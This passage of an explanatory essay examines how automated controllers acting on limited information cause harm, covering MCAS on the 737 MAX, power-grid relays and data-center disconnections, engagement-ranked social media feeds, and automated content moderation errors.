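MCAS acted as though the aircraft was close to a stall, but the right-hand sensor gave a normal reading, and the cockpit instruments showed a fairly level nose and a relatively high speed. The display software should have alerted the crew when the two sensors disagreed by 10 degrees or more for 10 seconds. Because of a bug, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. It is unclear how much the alert would have helped, since its checklist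 gave the crew nothing to do. The manuals did not mention MCAS. Boeing had asked the FAA to remove references to it from the flight manual a few hours after approving the more powerful version, and the official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been made more powerful.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people aboard. Again a sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS activated four times. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing had told pilots about the cutout switches, and the crew used them, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabilizer by hand. The flight data suggest that they restored the electric power, and that the nose went down again about five seconds after their last correction.

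### What Boeing changed

Since Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps retracted. It activates only once each time the angle rises too high, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than pilots can counteract by pulling on the column. Boeing had used some of these precautions years earlier, in the version of MCAS it built for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker.

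| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | At least two | One | Two |
| Movements each time the angle is high | One | Repeated | One |
| Effect of pulling back on the column | Switches MCAS off | Does not stop MCAS | Can overcome MCAS |

The other sensor worked on both flights, so comparing the two would have kept MCAS off. Limiting MCAS to one modest movement would probably also have saved both aircraft, even with a false reading. If each sensor gave a false high reading on one flight in 100,000, and the failures were independent, both would do so on one flight in ten billion. But ice or a repeated maintenance error can affect both sensors at once, leaving the limit on movement as the remaining protection. Sensor faults are not unusual. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites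 a count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them can show that one is wrong, but not which. MCAS can do nothing in that case, because the aircraft does not need it in ordinary flight. A controller that has to keep acting needs a third source of information to identify the wrong sensor.

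### Turkish Airlines 1951

An earlier model of the 737 had crashed in a similar way near Amsterdam on 25 February 2009. Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was descending towards the runway when the reading from its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, suddenly dropped from about 1,950 feet to minus 8. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, relied on that altimeter and cut the engines to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown.

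The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was working. As the aircraft lost speed, the autopilot raised the nose to stay on the approach path, which slowed the aircraft further. The crew noticed too late to recover from the stall, and nine of the 135 people on board died. The autothrottle could have detected the error without a second altimeter by checking how fast the reading changed, since no airliner can descend almost 2,000 feet in an instant.

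### Relays and the 2003 blackout

Power grids rely on many controllers that are even simpler. A *protective relay* typically measures current and voltage at one point and opens a circuit breaker if the readings indicate a fault, such as a short circuit. Disconnecting a damaged line protects the equipment, but the power the line carried then moves to other lines.

A distance relay, a common type of protective relay, divides voltage by current and disconnects the line if the result is too low. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the result falls, and it falls further when the fault is closer. But a heavily loaded line on a weakened grid also has low voltage and high current. A 345-kilovolt line has about 199 kilovolts between each wire and the ground, so at 1,000 amperes the result is about 199 ohms. If the voltage sags to 85% of normal and the current rises to 2,500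 amperes, the result is about 68 ohms, and a relay set to act below 70 ohms would disconnect a healthy line. Real relays also compare the timing of the voltage and current waves, which separates most heavy loads from faults but not all.

On 14 August 2003, several power lines in Ohio sagged into trees, and relays rightly disconnected them. Their power shifted to the remaining lines. Shortly after 4 p.m., a relay set to detect distant faults disconnected the Sammis–Star line because of overload and low voltage, although the line had no fault. The loss overloaded other lines, more relays acted, and within minutes about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no electricity.

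The relay could not distinguish a dangerous overload from a distant fault because both produced similar measurements. The right response to the overload was to reduce demand in the area, but only people with a wider view of the grid could order that. A bug had disabled the alarms in the local utility's control room, so its operators did not realize how bad things were. US rules now generally forbid relay settings that would disconnect a line at less than 150% of its rated load. This gives operators more time to act, but the relay still relies on the same measurements.

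### Data centers that leave the grid together

Consumers of electricity also protect themselves. Data center equipment switches to backup batteries and generators when the grid voltage is abnormal. On 10 July 2024, according to Power Magazine, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States and left a permanent fault. The line's breakers automatically reconnected it to test whether the fault had cleared. This routine step works when the cause is brief, such as a lightning strike, but because this fault was permanent, every attempt caused another dip in voltage.

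Many data centers count voltage dips to decide when to switch to backup power. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which writes reliability standards for the grid, described this logic in a 2025 presentation as "3 strikes you're out" (NERC, 2025). In northern Virginia, some 60 data centers with about 1,500 megawatts of demand moved to backup power at once. Staff at many sites have to switch back by hand after a series of faults, and the demand stayed off the grid for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*.

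NS Energy's *NERC on data centres and grid voltage disturbances* explains that a sudden loss of demand raises both the frequency and the voltage of the current. The frequency rises because generators are producing more power than is being used, and the voltage rises because less power flows through the lines. Planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for the loss of so much demand.

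The problem has since grown. About 1,500 more megawatts of demand disconnected in February 2025, and about 3,800 disconnected on 22 July 2026, the largest such event that the regional grid operator, PJM, has experienced. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings on the July event from PJM and the local utility, Dominion. Part of a line pulled loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. Relays cleared the fault each time it occurred, as designed. Data centers using 2,970 megawatts disconnected first. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect about a minute later. The two figures add up to slightly more than the estimated total. Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, compared with the normal 60. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes, and the customers reconnected within half an hour.

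Nobody lost power, and the grid had no serious trouble. PJM believes the data centers are too sensitive and should have stayed connected. But more information might not have changed what their equipment did, because its purpose is to protect the servers, and switching to backup power does that whatever happens to the grid. At least from the grid's side, the case looks more like misspecification than context ignorance, because the owners' goal leaves out the burden on everyone else.

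Regulators are introducing *ride-through* requirements, which specify how large and how long a disturbance equipment must tolerate before it disconnects. Six days before the July event, federal regulators had ordered the first enforceable standards for such customers, with a deadline of 31 December 2026. This first phase covers matters such as the data that owners must supply for planners' models. The ride-through minimums should follow in 2027, according to PJM. Cryptocurrency mines have the same weakness, and NERC (2026) separately reviewed how they drop off the grid during faults that relays have cleared normally.

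### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, local disconnections brought down the grid in Spain and Portugal. The two countries lost their entire supply, 25,638 and 5,900 megawatts respectively, in about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people were without electricity.

An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report on the Iberian blackout in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026) attributed the blackout to a combination of factors that led to fast voltage increases and cascading disconnections of generators. According to pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout*, voltage swings came first, followed by widespread shutdowns, especially of solar and wind plants, and then a cascade of further shutdowns because the voltage was too high.

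Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect themselves from damage. But generators can also hold voltage down by absorbing *reactive power*, the energy that flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. When a generator that is doing this disconnects, the grid loses that absorption and the lines carry less load, both of which raise the voltage further. This makes the next generator more likely to disconnect.

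A simplified example shows how a small difference can turn a minor incident into a collapse. Ten plants are set to disconnect at successive voltages from 435 to 444 kilovolts, one kilovolt apart, and the voltage has just reached 435. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 0.8 kilovolts, the first plant leaves, the voltage settles at 435.8, and the other nine stay connected. With a rise of 1.2 kilovolts per disconnection, the second plant leaves at 436.2, the third at 437.4, and soon all ten are gone. The plants follow the same rule in both cases. The outcome depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage for the remaining plants, which no plant measures.

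Some disconnections in Spain were incorrect even by local standards. Power Peak Digest reports that investigators linked some of the early losses, which totaled more than 2,500 megawatts, to protection systems but at first could not explain others. Manufacturers' data indicated that many small rooftop-scale solar units also shut down because of high voltage, which can happen even when voltage on the main transmission lines is within limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*.

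The panel also found gaps in how the Iberian system controlled voltage, so giving each plant more information would not have fully solved the problem. Even with complete information about the grid, a plant might have been able to avoid damage to itself only by harming its neighbours. The recommendations include better monitoring, more data exchange among companies, and stronger operating practices.

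### When local measurements are enough

One reason to use such simple controllers is speed. During the July 2026 fault in Virginia, 28,800 amperes flowed through the damaged line. Heating rises with the square of the current, so if the line normally carried 2,000 amperes, it was heating about 200 times as fast as usual. The relays cut off the current within two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds. A person cannot react in that time, and a relay that waits for data from elsewhere stops working properly if the communication link fails.

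A controller with few inputs is also easy to test. Engineers can check a relay's response across the whole range of currents and voltages it might receive, and planners can include its rule in their simulations. Relays routinely clear ordinary faults, and large blackouts are rare, though nobody can count the fires and wrecked transformers that relays have prevented. A large transformer can take more than a year to replace, but even in the Iberian blackout most of the equipment survived because it had disconnected, so operators could restore power in 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

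How well a simple relay works depends heavily on what it measures. A *differential relay* compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If they differ, some of the current is escaping inside, so there is a fault. Heavy demand raises both currents equally and does not trigger the relay. The relay can therefore tell an overload from a fault, even though it has no more information about the wider grid than the relay on the Sammis–Star line had. However, it protects only the equipment between its two measuring points, whereas distance relays can act as a backup when protection elsewhere fails.

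A controller that correctly diagnoses a fault can still cause problems if its action sets off other controllers. Engineers deal with this in advance by choosing thresholds and delays so that the relay nearest a fault acts first and the others wait. They use a model of the wider grid to choose these settings, but each relay stores only the settings.

Those settings can go out of date even if the device doesn't change. Grid operators had this problem with solar and wind plants, whose electronics also used to disconnect during minor disturbances. In 2019, PJM and its members adopted voluntary ride-through guidelines for those plants. Data centers then caused the same problem on the demand side. A threshold that was harmless in one building became dangerous when thousands of megawatts of demand in the same few counties responded to the same dip.

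## Feeds ranked by engagement

Unlike a protective relay, which acts on two or three measurements, a social media feed acts on thousands, but nearly all of them describe what people do on a screen. Most large platforms order posts by *engagement*, which means clicks, replies, shares, viewing time and similar behaviour. Because one formula ranks posts for so many people, a small bias in it can affect a whole country.

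### How a feed scores a post

X, the social network that used to be Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, a model takes in what a person has liked, replied to and shared, and predicts how likely that person is to take each of a list of actions on a new post. These include liking it, replying, reposting it, following its author, muting the author and reporting the post. The feed then ranks posts by

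score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

Actions such as replies have positive weights, and actions such as reports have negative ones.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent analysis of the code X released in August 2026, counted about sixty predictions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the post's link 20. Each predicted second of viewing added 0.004. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* puts the August weight for pressing "not interested" at −43.2. Rare actions need large weights because they would otherwise hardly affect the total.

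The table applies those weights to made-up predictions for two posts that one reader might see: a guide to repairing a tap and an insult to the reader's home town.

| Predicted action | Weight | Tap guide | Points | Insult | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 6% | 0.300 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 20 seconds | 0.080 | 20 seconds | 0.080 |
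| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.3% | −0.130 |
| Total | | | 0.173 | | 0.300 |

The insult scores much higher than the guide, although the reader is a fifth as likely to like it and six times as likely to dismiss it. Its lead comes from the replies, because X gives a furious reply the same weight as a grateful one. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the reader doesn't follow the account, but the insult would still lead with 0.225. If five in six of the predicted replies were angry and X gave those no points, the insult's score would fall to 0.050, well below the guide's.

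To make that correction, X would need to tell angry replies from friendly ones and decide not to reward the angry ones. It has recently done something similar for posts that fish for replies. A spam check labels these posts, and according to X's own description, predicted replies to them then don't count, although Mick could not confirm that this last step was switched on. X has also raised the penalty for "not interested" to −55.72.

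### Facebook's angry reactions

Facebook made a similar series of corrections. In January 2018 it announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between people over passive viewing. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021 show that Facebook gave a like one point and a reaction such as the angry face five, while a substantial comment could earn 30.

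People also comment when they quarrel. According to one of the internal documents, a Polish political party's social media team said it had increased its share of negative posts from about half to 80% because of the new ranking. Like the Amazon booksellers' programs, the formula did not account for its effect on others, in this case on what they chose to write.

Facebook's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content and low-quality news, according to documents reported by the *Washington Post*. The company had given an angry reaction the weight of five likes. It lowered this to four, later to one and a half, and in September 2020 to zero. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

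Facebook's failure looks more like misspecification than context ignorance. Users who pressed the angry face told Facebook quite directly how they felt, and for about three years the ranking formula counted that anger in the post's favour.

### What behaviour leaves out

The model behind X's feed analyses likes, replies, time spent, profile visits, blocks and mutes, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. This much behavioural data can predict a person's next action well, but it reveals much less about why the person acted. Someone may pause for a long time over a photograph because they like it, because it disgusts them or because something interrupted them. The data also rarely shows whether people were glad afterwards that they had seen a post, and it contains almost nothing about what happens after they put their phones away. Platforms can ask people through surveys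 and buttons, but few people answer.

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan studied the gap between what people do and what they are glad to have done. Their imaginary platform's sole aim is to make its users better off, but it can observe only their engagement. Each user has an impulsive side, which keeps going whenever the next item is tempting, and a considered side, which judges whether the time was well spent and can decide to stay off the platform altogether.

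In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a reader opens an app for news of friends, which, on reflection, she values at 10 points. Each further post wastes one point of her time but has some probability of tempting her to look at another.

| Chance of being tempted onwards | Average number of extra posts | Net value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 9 |
| 80% | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 | −9 |

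As the posts become more tempting, engagement rises and the reader gets less out of each visit. At 95% her best choice is to delete the app, and her engagement drops to zero. The full model also produces long sessions that are worth little to the user, and engagement that climbs steadily until people abruptly quit.

Longer sessions can also be a good sign, because people stay for posts they value. In the model, the effect of extra engagement on users depends on which features of the content the platform changed to get it. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish a reader who is enjoying herself from one who can't stop. But the model can only show what would follow if people were divided in this way. Experiments are needed to find out whether real feeds exploit that division.

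### Experiments on real feeds

The most direct test compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then rated all of these tweets in random order, outside normal use of the feed.

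The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed varied). Among political tweets, the difference was 0.75. The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them. Overall, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18.

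A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared 715 X users' answers to a questionnaire about their values with the posts in their feeds. The "For You" feed favoured posts that clashed with those values (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). In Fast Company Middle East, the researchers attribute this to people's tendency to reply to posts they object to and to X's ranking, which gives those rare replies much more weight than the many likes.

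Both studies examined what the feed contained, but neither tested whether it changed anyone's general views over time. The largest experiments on that question found no effect. Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran them during the 2020 US election and published the results in 2023. One team, led by Andrew Guess, studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and moved some of them to a chronological feed for three months. The users who were moved spent less time on the platforms, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But there was no measurable change in their political attitudes or their *affective polarization*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Other teams removed reshared posts from the feed, or cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and also found no effect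 on polarization.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking except for the position of one kind of post. For ten days, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to political opponents, and a browser extension moved them up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users. Seeing more of these posts made people angrier and sadder straight away. Affective polarization shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

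*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest test of this kind so far, assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion. Another added news from credible sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades. People who saw the alternative rankings spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but 0.32 minutes a day more on X. Their well-being did not change, and they reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms.

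### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked how people felt immediately after each tweet, while the Meta studies measured attitudes weeks or months later. Those attitudes, such as feelings about a political party, may not change even if a feed regularly annoys someone.

The experiments also changed the feed in different ways. Guess's experiment gave Facebook users a chronological feed, which removed the engagement formula but also changed much else. Users saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources, so some of the effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of doing harm.

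An experiment on X suggests another explanation, which is that switching off an algorithm does not undo its earlier effects. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 4,965 US users were paid to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from chronological to algorithmic became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the other way did not change their views. The algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Meta's volunteers had been using ranked feeds before their experiment began, so they may have resembled the people who switched to chronological.

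This explanation has limits. Only about 1,200 of the participants started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it over the default, so they may not be typical. Switching the algorithm on did not significantly change affective polarization either, so the asymmetry cannot by itself explain why Meta found no change in it. Critics of the Meta studies have pointed to the emergency measures Facebook took against misinformation around the 2020 election. If those measures had already made the ranked feed milder, removing it would have made less difference.

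None of these experiments measures how ranking affects what people write. When a few thousand volunteers get a different feed, politicians and publishers have no reason to change their posts. The Polish party's shift to negative posts suggests that this indirect effect could be large, but that evidence comes from one internal report about one party.

### Myanmar

All these experiments took place in the United States, where the companies' staff know the language and follow the politics. In Myanmar, Facebook's reach grew far faster than its knowledge of the country. Cheap mobile internet arrived there around 2014, and a UN fact-finding mission observed in 2018 that Facebook was the internet for most users.

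An early sign of the danger came in July 2014, when a false accusation that Muslim men had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook in Mandalay, and two people died in the riots that followed. A ranking formula counts the unusually high number of shares and comments on such a rumour, but it has no variable for whether the accusation is true or whether the readers live a few streets from the accused.

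In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The UN mission said that Facebook was a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and that the company's response was slow and ineffective. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Facebook commissioned to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, reached a similar conclusion in November 2018. Facebook agreed that before 2018 it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence offline.

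The company lacked basic local knowledge. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing flagged posts for Facebook spoke Burmese. Many phones in Myanmar encoded Burmese text in a non-standard way, which made it harder to detect hate speech automatically. Facebook's translation software turned one post that called for killing Muslims into a sentence about a rainbow. But researchers and activists had warned Facebook's staff about hate speech in Myanmar since at least 2013. As at Knight Capital, part of the organization had information that did not affect what its systems did.

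How much of the harm came from ranking is harder to determine. The UN mission did not measure how far posts had led to violence, and asked for an independent examination of that question. Members of the military also ran propaganda pages. The military-linked accounts and pages that Facebook removed in August 2018 had almost 12 million followers, many of whom would have seen the posts in a chronological feed too. The case shows that Facebook affected a country it barely understood, but not that engagement ranking caused the atrocities or that people would have been safe without it.

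### What courts and regulators have decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta appealed, disputing the jury's finding that it designed its platforms to hook young people without concern for their well-being (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

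Six million dollars is very little for Meta, but other claims against it are far larger. Another trial against the company opened in August, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion, according to Hutchinson's *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (2026). Meta has also agreed to pay up to $16.6 billion to settle a trial over accusations that it knowingly designed features to addict children (Sky News, *Meta agrees to pay up to $16.6bn*), though the settlement doesn't establish whether the accusations were true.

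The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which makes platforms responsible for their effects on users. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's design broke the law, partly because endless scrolling could put people into "autopilot mode". The fine could reach 6% of the worldwide revenue of TikTok's parent company, or about $11 billion if the company met its reported target for 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok called the findings categorically false. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook (NL Times, 2026, *Addictive design*).

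Endless scrolling is separate from ranking, since it would keep people on an app even if posts appeared in chronological order. The Commission turned to ranking in November, when it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed. It said the recommendation algorithm risked exposing children and vulnerable people to harmful content through a "rabbit hole effect", and TikTok rejected this as "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026)).

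The plaintiffs in the US cases say that Meta knew what held children's attention and used it. Their theory of harm differs from the one that fits Myanmar because they do not claim that Meta's systems had too little information about children.

### Whether a better-informed ranker would do less harm

Elon Musk, who owns X, called its algorithm "dumb" in January 2026 and promised to improve it. A more capable algorithm with more information about each user might serve people better, or it might just hold their attention for longer.

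Suppose half of an app's users are recovering gamblers. They watch a poker video for 25 minutes and other users watch it for 5, an average of 15. Everyone watches a cooking video for 16. A ranker that maximizes viewing time and cannot distinguish the two groups will show everyone the cooking video. If it can identify the gamblers, it will show them poker, and average viewing time will rise from 16 minutes to 20.5. Until then, the gamblers were protected because the ranker could not identify them. A ranker designed to show people what they would later be glad to have watched could use the same information to keep poker away from them.

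A user who feels worse after every visit may eventually leave, as in Kleinberg's model, so knowing more about its users could give a platform a selfish reason to prevent this. But people evidently return to feeds that upset them, at least for a while. Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms choose their algorithms partly by whether users keep coming back. The feed did make people happier, but it also made them angrier, sadder and more anxious.

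Gauthier and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing how extra information affects a feed designed for engagement, because it compared a chronological feed, which uses no predictions about behaviour, with X's algorithmic feed, which uses many. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more engaged, but their well-being did not significantly change. Stanford HAI says that a feed drifts away from what people care about as its algorithm gets smarter. That claim remains untested, because the study Stanford HAI describes compared two feeds rather than more and less advanced versions of one algorithm.

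The encouraging results all come from changing the goal of the ranking. Stray and colleagues gave their rankers new information, in the form of language models' assessments of what posts said, but they also designed them to rank posts by something other than engagement. Facebook improved its feed by giving less weight to a signal it already had. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's tweets by what that user said they wanted, the selected tweets were less angry and less partisan. But they had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them from the engagement-ranked feed.

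Their re-ranking also showed a limit to serving people's considered wishes. It removed much of the hostility towards the reader's own political side but left hostility towards the other side about as common as before, because readers were less bothered by it. Even with perfect information about its users, a ranker that gave them exactly what they wanted on reflection could still show hateful posts to people who sincerely want them, and the targets of those posts may not use the app at all.

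## Automated removal of posts whose meaning depends on context

Platforms can delete a hateful post instead of ranking it lower. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024. It estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes, not counting its action against large spam attacks. Software does much of this work, often with little more to go on than the picture, video or text itself, but whether a post breaks a rule can also depend on who posted it and why.

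### How enforcement works

The simplest method compares posts with material that people have already reviewed. When reviewers at Meta decide that an image breaks a rule, software converts it into a *hash*, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a *bank* for that rule. If another image matches, the software can delete it or cover it with a warning screen. Reviewers can also bank acceptable images so that the software leaves matches alone. The software can check new uploads or everything already on the platform. *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation, describes this process. Meta also takes part in a database of terrorist content that several companies share, as CDT (2022), a digital rights group, noted in a comment on the case.

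Matching finds only what reviewers have seen before. For new material, platforms use *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples to estimate how likely a post is to break a given rule. The platform sets thresholds for acting on these estimates. It might delete posts that score above 95%, send those between 70% and 95% to a person, and leave the rest up. A lower threshold for deletion removes more violations but also more innocent posts.

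Removing a post often triggers a penalty for the account. Platforms record strikes, restrict what the user can do and eventually disable the account, though a serious violation can lead to an immediate ban. Meta sometimes disables an account over a single element, such as its name or profile picture, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

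According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, users can appeal unless Meta has extreme safety concerns, and Meta also restores posts when it finds a mistake on its own. An appeal is the main chance to add facts that the software lacked.

### One wrong entry in a matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon version of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta automatically removed the post sixteen months later because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images linked to criminal organizations. The post had three views and no complaints.

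The software removed other copies too. Users appealed against 215 of these removals and won 210 times. Each successful appeal restored one copy but left the entry in the bank. The appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time of the removal, but the cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case. This user's appeal had failed because Meta wrongly decided that the cartoon broke a different rule. Meta barred the Board from disclosing the total number of removals.

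A bank changes the pattern of errors. Suppose a reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable images, and an acceptable image has 1,000 copies. If reviewers assess each copy separately, they will remove about 50. If one reviewer's decision goes into a bank and applies to every copy, there is a 95% chance that no copies are removed and a 5% chance that all of them are. Both methods remove 50 copies on average, but the bank can remove the image from the whole platform.

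Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image went into this bank. If their mistakes were independent, requiring two would cut the 5% chance of a mistake to 0.25%. But two people can misread a cartoon for the same reason, and the safeguard failed in this case.

The appeals should have exposed the error quickly. If one appeal in five succeeds when an image belongs in the bank, the chance that the first five all succeed is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Five straight successes would have been a good reason to suspend the entry. In Meta's case, 210 appeals succeeded, but, as with the e-mails at Knight Capital, the information did not reach the part of the system that acted. Meta later described new processes for re-reviewing banked images and early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find errors (Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*).

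### What the software could not tell

The cartoon broke no rule wherever it appeared, so correcting one entry solved the problem. Other posts are harder to moderate because their meaning depends on more than the image.

In 2020 an Instagram user posted eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, with labels such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five photographs showed uncovered nipples, and a classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post, according to CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law. Instagram's rules allowed nudity that raised awareness of breast cancer, and the company restored the post after the Oversight Board took the case. The Board recommended telling users when software had made the decision, letting them appeal to a person in certain cases, and improving the detection of text in images. Better text detection could work because the picture contained text that showed its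 medical meaning, which the classifier did not use.

Human reviewers can also miss context within a post. An Instagram user in Argentina posted a political poem as a *carousel*, a series of images in one post. Reviewers assessed only the image that contained slurs, and Meta wrongly removed part of the poem. The Oversight Board's *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina* recommends showing reviewers the entire carousel.

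The meaning of the "Napalm Girl" photograph depends on its history. Nick Ut's 1972 picture shows a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. When the Norwegian writer Tom Egeland posted it on Facebook in August 2016, the company removed it and banned him from posting for 24 hours. Norwegians reposted it in protest, and the public broadcaster KQED reported that Facebook removed one copy after another. Norway's prime minister accused the company of editing history (South China Morning Post). Facebook at first replied that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a nude child in one instance and not in others, according to Khaosod English's *Facebook Backtracks on ‘Napalm Girl’ Censorship* (2016). It then reversed its decision, citing the picture's historical importance.

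The main fault here was probably in Facebook's rule against child nudity, which made no allowance for history. The photograph itself was easy to recognize. Once the company had decided to make an exception, matching could have helped, because the photograph's history is the same whoever posts it. A single entry in a bank of acceptable images could protect every copy. But this works only for pictures that somebody has already recognized as historic, and many records of a war are new.

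In June 2017 YouTube began using machine learning to find objectionable videos. Over the following months about 180 channels connected with Syria closed, according to Hadi al-Khatib, a founder of the Syrian Archive, which preserves evidence of war crimes (The New Arab). His group worked with YouTube to restore about 20 of these channels, with some 400,000 videos between them. Eliot Higgins, founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, complained that YouTube could delete a whole channel over a few wrong flags (ITPro's *YouTube wrongly removes Syria conflict videos*). By 2021 the Archive had helped restore more than 650,000 videos, a fraction of the total removed, according to the Kurdish outlet Rudaw.

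In Syria, the context that mattered was the uploader's purpose. The same video of an execution is propaganda when the killers post it to win recruits and evidence when an archive posts it to help prosecutors.

*A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (The New York Times, 2022) describes a father in San Francisco, whom it calls Mark, who photographed an infection on his young son's genitals so that a doctor could assess it. His phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, and Google's software flagged them as child sexual abuse. Google closed his account and reported him to the authorities, and the police investigated. The pictures were innocent because a father had taken them for his son's doctor, but the images themselves might not show that.

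The police cleared Mark and a father in Houston whom Google had reported in similar circumstances. But Google refused to restore Mark's account even after he sent it the police department's finding that he had committed no crime, according to EFF, another digital rights group. Google had the missing facts by the time it refused, so ignorance of context can explain only why it flagged the photograph.

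Nobody knows how common such mistakes are. In 2021 Google filed more than 600,000 reports of child abuse material and disabled more than 270,000 accounts (IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022)). The *Times* found two wrongly accused fathers, but others may have had strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Why most flags can be wrong

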